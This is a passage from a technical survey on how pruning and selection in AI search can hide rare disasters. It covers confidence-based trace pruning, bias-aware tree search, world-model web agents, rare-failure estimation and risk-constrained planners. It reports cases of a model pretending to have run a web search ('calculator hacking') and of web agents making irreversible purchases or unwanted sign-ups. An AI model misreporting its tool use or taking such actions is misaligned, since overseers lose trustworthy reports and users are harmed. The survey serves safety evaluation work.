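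The thoughts such a model leaves out depend on which ones it is likely to write. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, tends to concentrate probability on a narrower range of solutions. Sampling several times then helps less, because the samples resemble each other.

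For example, suppose a model raises a safety concern in 5% of its chains before this training and 0.1% afterwards. The chance that at least one of 64 chains raises it falls from 96% to 6%. The training made the concern rarer before any search began, so there is no discarded branch to inspect. Li and colleagues changed the training to preserve variety, which improved accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 1.0% to 1.3% over the best alternatives. They did not test whether the change also preserved warnings.

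### Stopping parallel attempts early

Many systems run a reasoning model several times on the same problem and choose the answer by vote. The attempts, often called traces, don't branch from one another, but a program can still prune them by stopping some early.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which stops a trace when the model's confidence drops. The confidence at each token is the negative of the average log probability of the most likely candidates for that token. When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities, so the confidence is high.

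The program first completes 16 traces and records the lowest average confidence over any 2,048-token stretch in each. The strict version then sets a threshold that only the top 10% of these traces would pass, and stops any later trace whose confidence falls below it. The remaining traces vote, weighted by confidence. The program stops once one answer has 95% of the vote, or after 512 traces.

With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, this cut generated text by 84.7% on the maths contest AIME 2025 and raised accuracy from 97.1% to 97.9%. On another contest, HMMT 2025, it cut generated text by 76.2%, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.0%.

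In a related test, Fu and colleagues completed every trace and then kept the 10% with the most confident endings. Accuracy rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT. They blame the drop on problems where the model was confidently wrong and the filter therefore removed traces with the right answer. Keeping 90% of the traces avoided the drop.

Low confidence often comes with words like "wait" and "however". Fu and colleagues observe that repeating these words tends to precede errors, which is why stopping there works well on maths problems. But a model may also write "wait" when it notices that a plan has a dangerous side effect. Confidence-based pruning might therefore cut warnings more often than confident approval, though this is an inference that contest problems can't test.

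*Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) trains a small scorer on the model's internal activity instead of using confidence scores, which it notes can be badly calibrated. It also warns that two traces can look alike without being redundant, so removing similar traces may discard a correct answer.

*DeepPrune* (2025) uses a model to predict which unfinished traces will give the same answer, then lets at most 20 traces from the largest group finish. If the model puts every trace in its own group, the program treats this as an error and finishes a random sample of 32. This protects against one kind of mistake, but normally a conclusion that only a few traces were heading towards never reaches the vote. A majority vote would probably have rejected it anyway, but without pruning someone could still have read it.

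### Cutting a branch only when the gap is large enough

*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Best-Arm Identification Under Bounded Systematic Bias* (Qian, 2026) proposes a more careful rule, PAC-MCTS, which accounts for how wrong the scores might be. The program scores each branch repeatedly and calculates a range that should contain the branch's true value. It cuts a branch only if the top of that range is below the bottom of the leading branch's range by a chosen margin.

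The range allows for random variation, which shrinks with repeated scoring, and for a systematic bias of up to *L*, which doesn't. Suppose *L* is 0.1, the margin is zero and the program has scored each branch often enough to make random variation negligible. Each range then extends 0.1 either side of the average score, so the program cuts a branch only if its average is more than 0.2 below the leader's. The best branch can't fall that far behind, because the bias can lower its average by at most 0.1 and raise the leader's by at most 0.1.

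The drawback is that many bad branches survive. Bias can also make a bad branch look up to 0.2 closer to the leader than it is, so the program is certain to cut it only if the true gap exceeds 0.4, or 4*L*.

Qian tested the rule in a simulated choice among 50 options, with the best one ahead by 0.25. When the bias was 5% of that gap, the rule cut 99.1% of the options and found the best one 97% of the time. When the bias was 40% of the gap, it still found the best one 98% of the time, but it did so by cutting only 8.9% of the options. Ordinary UCT succeeded 42% of the time.

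Scoring a branch many times and averaging the scores doesn't correct for bias. Qian asked a language model to score possible next cities in 24 route-planning problems. When the best next city wasn't the nearest one, keeping only the four highest-scoring cities discarded the best one 57.5% of the time with one score per city, and 64.4% of the time with the average of 16 scores.

The guarantee also depends on knowing *L*. In a test on the board game Amazons, Qian set *L* at the 99th percentile of errors measured on expert positions, so that extreme outliers would not affect it. But a position the scorer disastrously misjudges is likely to be one of those outliers.

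A later version, PAC-CF, learns its cut-off from practice tasks. The program runs without the new pruning rule, and a checker identifies the branches that led to a valid solution. For each task, the program records the largest gap by which the best-scoring valid branch trailed the leader. It sets the cut-off wide enough to cover 95% of tasks.

On puzzles, planning problems and tool-use tasks, this pruning reduced requests to the model by a modest 6% to 9% on average, with little change in success. The guarantee applies only to new tasks that resemble the practice tasks. It also covers only the branching points that the unpruned search would have reached, and pruning can lead the search to other branching points.

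Both versions protect good branches, but neither ensures that the search includes the worst outcome. Applying the PAC-MCTS rule to the possible outcomes of one action could cause serious harm. In the die game, the rule would cut the outcome worth −300 almost at once because its value is so far below that of the outcome worth +6. The −300 outcome is worse, but the program can't choose to avoid it at a chance node.

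### Agents that predict what an action will do

This matters for agents because their actions have effects outside the text. When an agent clicks a button on a website, the site determines what happens next.

Some agents use a world model, which predicts the result of an action before the agent takes it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduces WebDreamer, in which a language model simulates the state that each candidate action would lead to and scores it. The agent uses the scores to choose an action. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, train a separate model to make the predictions.

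The website's response is a chance node in the search tree, or an opponent node if the site is trying to trick the agent. The world model's prediction replaces that response. An agent that asks for one prediction per action plans for a single outcome, much as FF-Replan did.

Suppose that deleting a file normally moves it to a recycle bin, but erases it permanently one time in 100. Even if the world model's probabilities are correct, a single sampled prediction misses the permanent deletion 99% of the time, and 20 predictions all miss it 82% of the time. If the world model incorrectly assigns this outcome a probability of 1 in 10,000, 20 predictions all miss it 99.8% of the time. Importance sampling could make the rare outcome appear more often, but it can't correct the world model's estimate of its probability.

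Even a good prediction can leave out a side effect. Web pages are long and repetitive, so Chae and colleagues train their world model to describe only the important differences between one page and the next. This makes the predictions more useful for finishing a task. But if the description omits a newly ticked box for a paid subscription, the score will not reflect it.

A short horizon can also hide harm. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) follows WebDreamer in predicting only one step ahead. If ticking a box has no visible effect until the site charges the user at checkout, a one-step prediction won't show the charge.

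The model that proposes an action may also predict and score its result. Wei and colleagues describe a method of this kind, RAP, for reasoning problems. If the model hasn't learned that a button is dangerous, it may propose pressing it, predict a harmless result and score that result highly. KataGo had a similar problem when its prior and value estimate shared a mistake. Using separate models should help if they don't have the same gaps in what they've learned.

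There is little published evidence on how often these predictions miss something harmful. Chae and colleagues found that models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lacked a working world model, and that adding one helped agents choose better actions on the web benchmarks WebArena and Mind2Web. Models have improved greatly since, so those results are a poor guide to current agents. *WebSynthesis* (2025) notes that planning with a world model depends heavily on how realistic the model is, which limits how far an agent can rely on such planning for live decisions.

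Task success is also a poor measure of missed harm. An agent can book the right flight but also sign the user up for an unwanted subscription, and a test that checks only the booking will count that as a success. To measure missed harm, researchers could carry out every candidate action on copies of websites, list everything that changed, and compare the list with the predictions.

### Actions that cannot be undone

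Instead of relying on predictions, agents could take actions and go back if the results are bad. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* cites Koh and colleagues' work on tree search as an example of planning that depends on such backtracking. It also explains why backtracking is difficult on real websites, where an agent may submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings. The browser's back button does not cancel an order. Chae and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket.

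In chess or maths, a program can examine a disastrous line and reject it, losing only computing time, but an agent that explores with real actions causes the disaster by examining the line. If it tries five actions and each has an independent 1% chance of doing permanent damage, the chance of damage before it chooses one is about 5%. Cutting suspicious actions without trying them therefore reduces this risk, even if it sometimes loses the best action. A program can go further and forbid certain actions whatever their scores.

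Simulation lets an agent examine dangerous actions safely, but it doesn't help if all the candidates are bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* points out that in that case, earlier agents still had to carry out one of them, possibly with irreversible results. The paper's agent sends poorly rated actions back to the model that proposed them, with the reasons for the low ratings, so that the model can suggest something better. This can prevent a mistake that the simulation reveals, but if the world model doesn't predict the danger, the action gets a good rating and the agent has no reason to reconsider it.

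## Can the same selection hide rare failures from testers?

When a search overlooks a danger, testers may still catch it by running the system many times and reading the results. But if the system stores only the outputs it selects, testers can't see the ones it rejected. A best-of-N system with a reliable scorer can therefore have no dangerous outputs in its logs even though its model sometimes writes dangerous drafts. Those logs would mislead developers who relied on them to decide whether to save money by drawing only one draft per request.

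Selection hides failures that are spread thinly over many requests. If the dangerous drafts instead come from a few requests for which almost every draft is dangerous, the scorer has no better draft to select, and the failures reach the log.

Thinly spread failures seem to be common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. It first took one answer to each by greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable next token, then drew 10,000 random answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

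| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding is a severe form of pruning because it keeps only one token at each step. A tester who relied on it would see no difference between the Llama-3.1 and Qwen models, which clearly differ after 10,000 sampled answers.

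Another language model judged the answers. With so many answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would still flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The figure for Olmo is low, so the actual judge was probably more accurate than that, but false alarms may still explain some of the increase.

### Testing one system and running another

Testers can also go wrong by testing the model without the search that users will get. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 single draws, and a tester reads 1,000 of them. The tester has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. If the developers then deploy the model with best-of-64 and the scorer ranks the bad output highest, that output will appear in about 0.64% of answers. If the scorer ranks it last, it will practically never appear, and a tester who did find it might hold back a safe system.

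Even small differences between the test and the live system can matter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has a new model rewrite the next answer in past conversations, then uses an automatic grader to count the misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

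The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and live environments, and suspect that the main cause was a different sampling pipeline. If the environments had matched perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The mismatch may not have involved value-guided search, but adding or removing a search step between testing and deployment would create the same kind of mismatch.

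### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the test does match the live system, and nothing goes wrong. As with a planner's simulated runs, *n* independent tests all miss a failure of probability *p* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, that falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / *n*

at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. Ten thousand clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%, which means 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the tester would need 3 million clean tests.

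The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 prompts run 100 times each, then *n* is only 100 for failures that occur only on certain prompts, and up to 3% of prompts could cause the failure. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, describe a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million crash-free miles to show that its car is worth deploying. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

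### Learning from weaker agents

Testers can do better by searching for failures than by testing at random. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives a car and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent controls a humanoid body and fails if the body falls over. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

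The finished agent fails too rarely to provide many examples to learn from. But agents fail much more often early in training, so the researchers trained a neural network on those earlier failures. The network takes a starting position and a description of the agent, such as how long it has trained, and predicts the chance of failure. To find a failure in the finished agent, the program draws many starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new positions until the agent fails.

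The predictor also helps estimate the failure rate by importance sampling. The program draws starting positions in proportion to their natural probability times the square root of their predicted risk, then reweights the results. The first two rows of the table give medians for five agents, and the last two give the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate within a factor of three.

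| Goal | Random testing | Failure predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find a humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the median agent, the search reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 in the humanoid task. The reduction is smaller for estimating a failure rate, because the estimate has to cover all the important kinds of failure, while a search only has to find one failure.

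The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions. Suppose the agent has two equally common kinds of failure, and the predictor assigns a risk of 1% to starting positions that lead to the first kind but one in a million to those that lead to the second. The square roots of these risks are 0.1 and 0.001, so the program draws positions that lead to the second kind 100 times less often. A test that finds 100 failures of the first kind will find one of the second on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. If it finds none, the estimated failure rate will be about half the true one. A program that always runs the position with the highest predicted risk may never find the second kind.

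Past failures can be a poor guide to where a finished agent will fail. A simpler search restarted the finished agent from every position that had caused a failure during training. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those positions but still failed from others.

Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against rates measured over millions of ordinary episodes. Their standard of accuracy, within a factor of three, is loose because an estimate that left out half the failures would meet it. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Random tests don't depend on the predictor, but the rule of three still limits what testers can conclude from them.

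### Finding the likeliest accident

Adaptive stress testing uses tree search to look for accidents. The search chooses the random events in a simulation to try to make the system fail, so it treats chance nodes much like opponent nodes. Unlike an ordinary opponent, it is penalized for choosing improbable events.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search, a form of MCTS, controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. It received a bonus for a near-collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise, it lost more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed. The score also included the logarithm of each event's probability, which steered the search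 toward likely accidents over unlikely ones.

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction, so the pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. The system reversed the instruction too late. Other near-collisions depended on pilots first manoeuvring against the instruction, which Lee and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice.

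The encounters began in situations likely to lead to a near-collision, and the search then chose events to cause one, so the 18 per cent figure is not an accident rate. In ordinary simulations of nearly 6 million encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

In the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. MCTS rarely visits branches that look unpromising, and here a branch looks promising if the aircraft end up close together. The search could therefore miss an accident if small changes to the events that cause it leave the aircraft far apart. The method also needs a realistic simulator, since it can find only accidents the simulator can produce.

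A variant runs a new system and an old one side by side and looks for accidents that only the new one has. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. The method helps a tester check whether an update has introduced new dangers, even if it has made the system safer overall.

### A pendulum with two ways to fall

Knowing the most likely accident isn't enough to estimate how often accidents happen. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum fell to the left or the right in about 2 of every 100,000 runs.

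They trained a neural network to use the pendulum's current position and speed to choose pushes that made it fall much more often. They then reweighted the runs to correct for this. Because real falls were too rare to learn from at first, they began training with a milder definition of failure and gradually made it stricter. This assumes the tester can measure how close a run came to failing.

With 50,000 runs per method, plain sampling would find about one fall, and its estimates were off by about 100% on average. The best learned samplers were off by 10% to 11%.

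When the pushes could have any strength, a single learned sampler tended to find only one of the two ways to fall. Its estimates were about half the true rate and nearly the same in all ten repetitions, so a tester who repeated the experiment to check the result would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Using two samplers, each specialised in one side, reduced the average error from 51% to 10%.

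Nobody knows how many ways a car or a language model can fail, whereas a pendulum can clearly fall in only two. Corso and colleagues report that their method failed in early experiments where the sampler had to control many disturbances at once.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

Language models have no obvious equivalent of the distance between two aircraft, which makes it harder to tell whether a search is getting closer to a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began with the simplified problem of estimating how likely a small model is to rank a particular token first, given random input text. They ran models of one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to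 about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to expect plain sampling to produce even one case of a chosen token ranking first.

One approach tested was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having oversampled them. The other, activation extrapolation, needs no examples of such inputs. Its best version records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 records give more than 4 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

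Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling depends on finding an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make its inputs practically impossible to recover. No practical search could find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

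Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this weakness matters in practice. On the same test problems, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know.

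Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates and added a method that applies splitting to the model's internal activity. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation did better than their method because it tends to overestimate. Activation extrapolation may therefore be the better choice for a tester worried about a catastrophe, though it will also cause more false alarms.

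These experiments involve single tokens and inputs made of independently chosen tokens. Angell and colleagues worked with whole answers from larger models. They drew answers from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then reweighted them to estimate how often the original model gives harmful answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

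They also found that ordinary rewording can change the risk. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million, but for the riskiest of 25 rewordings it was about 1 in 700. A tester who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have had little idea of the risk in use.

Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem without using the model's internals. It estimates the probability of extreme resource use for ten open-weight and two frontier models.

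### Forecasting failures from the riskiest requests

A developer may also want to predict what will happen across far more requests than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. It then extrapolates from the riskiest requests using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

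If *Q*(*n*) is the probability of bad behaviour for the riskiest request one would expect among *n*, the method assumes that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

for large *n*. It finds the constants *C* and *k* by fitting a line, on suitable logarithmic scales, to the ten riskiest test requests.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

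Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, with deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, so they did not count other texts with the same content.

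An estimate that is off by a factor of ten is still accurate enough to distinguish a failure expected once a day from one expected once a decade. The bigger uncertainty is whether the riskiest test requests resemble the ones that will cause trouble later. The experiments drew both sets of requests from the same source, and Jones and colleagues left the study of changes in how people use the model to future work. A smooth curve through ten requests also can't predict a failure that has a separate cause and affects one request in a million but none of those tested.

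*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examines this extrapolation and warns that estimates of how quickly extreme results become rarer can produce false positives. It proposes checking how well the curve fits and whether the estimate changes with the cut-off for an extreme result.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead changes the model being tested. It repeatedly divides the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment, then fine-tunes the model so that Jones and colleagues' method accurately predicts its worst result. The paper notes that importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Forecasting can avoid this danger, but training on known tasks does not ensure that the model will fail predictably on a kind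 of task absent from both sets.

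## Which changes to search keep rare disasters in view, and what do they cost?

A developer can change the search to account for rare disasters before the program acts, rather than relying on tests to expose rare failures. The developer can change what the program tries to maximise, its rule for dropping branches, or how it estimates harm.

### Giving the worst cases more weight

A common alternative to the plain average is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst given fraction of cases. Take the earlier gamble, action A, which pays 100 with probability 0.999 and loses 1,000,000 otherwise. The worst 1% of cases contains the whole 0.1% chance of disaster plus 0.9% of ordinary results, so the CVaR is

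(0.001 × −1,000,000 + 0.009 × 100) / 0.01 = −99,910

A program that maximises CVaR therefore chooses action B, which always pays 50. A program that maximises the plain average also chooses B, because A averages −900.1. The two programs would choose differently if A normally paid 2,000. A's average would then be 998, so the program that maximises the average would choose A. Its CVaR would be −98,200, so the program that maximises CVaR would still choose B.

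But a risk measure can only account for outcomes that the search has kept. If the search has already dropped the disaster, every remaining outcome of A is worth 100, so the average and the CVaR at any fraction are both 100, and both programs choose A. Sampling causes the same problem. A set of 500 simulated runs contains no disaster 61% of the time, and the estimated CVaR is then 100. If the disaster appears once, it is one of the five runs that make up the worst 1%, and the estimate is −199,920, about twice as bad as the true figure.

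### Tail risk inside a tree search

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, build CVaR into MCTS. Their program records rewards and costs separately. It tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost in the worst cases within a budget. At each node it follows the action with the highest value of

*Q* + *b* × *s* − *λ* × (*tail cost* + *c* × *s* − *budget*)

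*Q* is the action's average reward, *tail cost* is the CVaR of its costs so far, and *b* and *c* are constants. *s* is large for actions with few visits. The weight *λ* rises when the tail cost exceeds the budget and falls otherwise.

An action with few visits therefore gets both a bonus for possible reward and a deduction for possible cost. When *λ* is larger than *b*/*c*, the deduction is larger than the bonus, and the search steers away from actions it has rarely tried. It may miss a good action as a result, but the deduction won't make a dangerous one look safe.

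The guarantee requires enough visits to every node inside the tree. With one kind of cost and no step costing more than 1, suppose the designer wants to be 95% sure that the true tail cost exceeds the budget by at most 0.1. According to the formula, each node needs about 148,000 visits if the tail is the worst 10% of cases, 15 million for the worst 1%, and 1.5 billion for the worst 0.1%. Making the fraction ten times smaller takes 100 times as many visits. (The paper's introduction describes a smaller value of its parameter *α* as more cautious, but by its own definition a larger one is.)

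Zhang and colleagues also prove that, over *T* simulations, the total reward lost relative to the best plan within budget grows no faster than √(*T* ln *T*), so the average loss per simulation shrinks towards zero.

A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to the estimated tail cost because early samples may be misleading. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to the position, not to each action, so every action there gets the same margin. It can make the program more cautious overall by raising *λ*, but it doesn't single out the action with the hidden disaster.

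The researchers tested both versions in a simulator with four kinds of traffic. On the highway, ordinary MCTS earned an average reward of 0.414 and had a tail cost of 0.695 over the worst 10% of cases. The CVaR version raised the reward to 0.763 and lowered the tail cost to 0.298, while W-MCTS reached 0.836 and 0.236. Results were similar in the other three settings.

These are large improvements, but ordinary MCTS had an average cost of 0.573 on the highway, so the dangers were far from rare. It is also unclear whether the planners met their budget of 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20 steps. Every method, including ordinary MCTS, met it if the reported costs are totals, but none did if they are averages per step.

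### Limits on average cost

Other planners limit the average loss instead of the tail. The disaster in action A contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average loss, so a limit of 500 would rule A out. A certain loss of 1,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 count equally toward the limit.

*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) describes a planner that stores the best available trade-offs between cost and reward at each position. It then mixes two actions, if necessary, to use up the cost limit exactly.

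For example, suppose a crash counts as 1 toward the limit, a safe route earns a reward of 2, and a risky route earns 10 but has a 20% chance of a crash. With an average limit of 0.05, the planner takes the risky route a quarter of the time, earning 4 on average and crashing on 5% of trips. But each trip on the risky route still has a 20% chance of a crash, so a limit on the average can allow a risk on individual trips that nobody would accept.

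Kurečka and colleagues compared their planner with two older ones on grids with gold and traps and on a model of Manhattan traffic. One of the older planners, RAMCP, ignores costs until it chooses an action, so the tree it builds in pursuit of reward contains poor evidence about danger. In the larger environments, when some cost was allowed, RAMCP stayed within the limit in at most half of the test cases, compared with 80% to 100% for the new planner.

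The other, CC-POMCP, usually stayed within the limit but could be far too cautious. In Manhattan it rejected nearly all requests for maintenance work, and its payoff was up to ten times lower.

Storing the trade-offs takes time. On the small grids with fatal traps, the new planner ran 324 simulations per decision in the time that CC-POMCP ran 954 and RAMCP ran 2,580. If 1 simulation in 1,000 ended in disaster, a set of 324 would miss it 72% of the time, and a set of 2,580 would miss it 8% of the time. A better rule for handling costs can therefore make the search less likely to find a rare one.

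### Limits on the chance of failure

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure, however bad the failure is. *ConstrainedZero*, by Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), adds one to an AlphaZero-style planner. Its neural network estimates the probability that a plan will fail, as well as the prior and the value. The search combines this estimate with the immediate risk. If an action has a 1% chance of failing now and, if it doesn't, a 2% chance of failing later, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.98%. The planner applies the usual PUCT rule to the actions whose failure probability is below the limit.

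When no action is below the limit, the planner raises the limit at that position enough to allow at least one action, then gradually lowers it again if the estimates improve.

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three tasks: stopping at the right point on a line despite poor sensors, avoiding another aircraft, and storing carbon dioxide underground without a leak. The table gives failure rates over 100 runs.

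| Version | Stopping (limit 1%) | Aircraft (limit 1%) | Carbon storage (limit 5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full planner | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Fixed limit | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| Search without the network | 1% | 32% | 100% |
| Failure estimate alone | 80% | 0% | 0% |

A fixed limit did much worse than an adjustable one, although it might be expected to be safer. This is possibly because when every action exceeds a fixed limit, all of them score zero, so the scores no longer separate the safest action from the most dangerous. The version that used only the failure estimate never caused a leak, but it earned nothing from storing carbon.

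The full planner's results match the limits, but 100 runs can't confirm a limit of 1%. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of 3%. A 1% limit would also allow action A, whose disaster has a probability of 0.1%. To exclude A, the designer would have to set the limit below 0.1%, and the failure estimate would have to be accurate at that level.

### Allowing for a wrong model

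The planners described so far treat their simulator's probabilities as correct. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) presents robust sparse sampling, which assumes that these probabilities may be wrong by up to a stated amount, *ρ*, and plans for the worst case within that range.

Ordinary sparse sampling draws a fixed number of next states for each action, values each one by looking further ahead in the same way, and takes the average. The robust version assumes that a total failure, worth zero, is always possible. In effect, it replaces the best fraction *ρ* of the samples with total failures. With 50 samples and *ρ* at 0.1, it counts the five best as zero. If all 50 were worth 0.8, the average would fall to 0.72.

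This can make the program allow for a disaster that no sample contains. Suppose 500 samples of action A all return 100, and the designer sets *ρ* to 0.001 and the value of total failure to −1,000,000. The robust value of A is then 0.999 × 100 − 1,000 = −900.1, which is correct. But if the program applies the same adjustment to B, B's value falls from 50 to −950.05, and A still ranks higher. The program chooses B only if someone has specified that B's result is certain.

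In their experiments, the researchers similarly applied the robust calculation only where they knew the model was unreliable. In one experiment, an agent crossed an icy 8 × 8 grid with holes. It moved in its intended direction 40% of the time and otherwise slipped sideways. The planner's model was right except next to holes, where it underestimated the chance of slipping. With *ρ* at 0.1, the robust planner scored 0.177 and the ordinary one 0.172, a difference within the margin of error. At 0.3 the scores were 0.145 and 0.109, and at 0.6 they were 0.118 and 0.080. An ordinary planner with a correct model scored 0.249, so the robust calculation recovered only part of the score lost to the model's error.

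In the second experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a cart that became much less stable in one narrow zone. The robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the extra instability was mild, and better when it was severe.

The robust calculation adds little work, mainly sorting the samples at each node. Most of the computation goes into the underlying search. On the icy grid, four actions, 50 samples per action and three steps give 8 million paths, and a fourth step would give 1.6 billion. At the experiment's settings with *ρ* at 0.1, guaranteeing an error below 0.3 would take over 2 trillion samples per action at each node, instead of 50.

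Shazman and colleagues also point out that the designer must know *ρ*, which is hard to estimate when conditions change.

### Dropping branches by probability and loss

A program can account for possible losses when it prunes. It multiplies each outcome's probability by an upper bound on its loss, then drops outcomes starting with the smallest product, stopping before the sum of the dropped products exceeds a tolerance.

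Suppose a web agent is considering clicking a button that has 100 possible results, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Ninety-five of them could cost the user at most $5, and five could empty an account holding $20,000. The 95 add at most 95 × 0.001 × $5, or about $0.48, to the expected loss, while each of the other five adds up to $20. With a tolerance of $1 in expected loss, the program drops the 95 and examines the five. A probability cut-off would have to keep or drop all 100, because they are equally likely.

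Small omissions add up, so the tolerance has to cover their total. If that total stays below the gap between the best action and the next best, dropping outcomes from the best action can't have changed the choice.

The bound on the loss must be independent of the branch's value estimate, which may be wrong exactly where the disaster lies. It could come from the account's spending limit, for example, or whether the user can restore a deleted file. If the designer knows only one bound for all branches, the rule becomes an ordinary probability cut-off, which for the choice between A and B is the 1 in 20,000 calculated earlier.

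A program that drops outcomes can at least report how much probability it left out. For action A, it would report a value of 100 with 0.1% of the probability unexamined. A reader who knows that losses can reach 1,000,000 can then calculate that the true value could be as low as −900.1.

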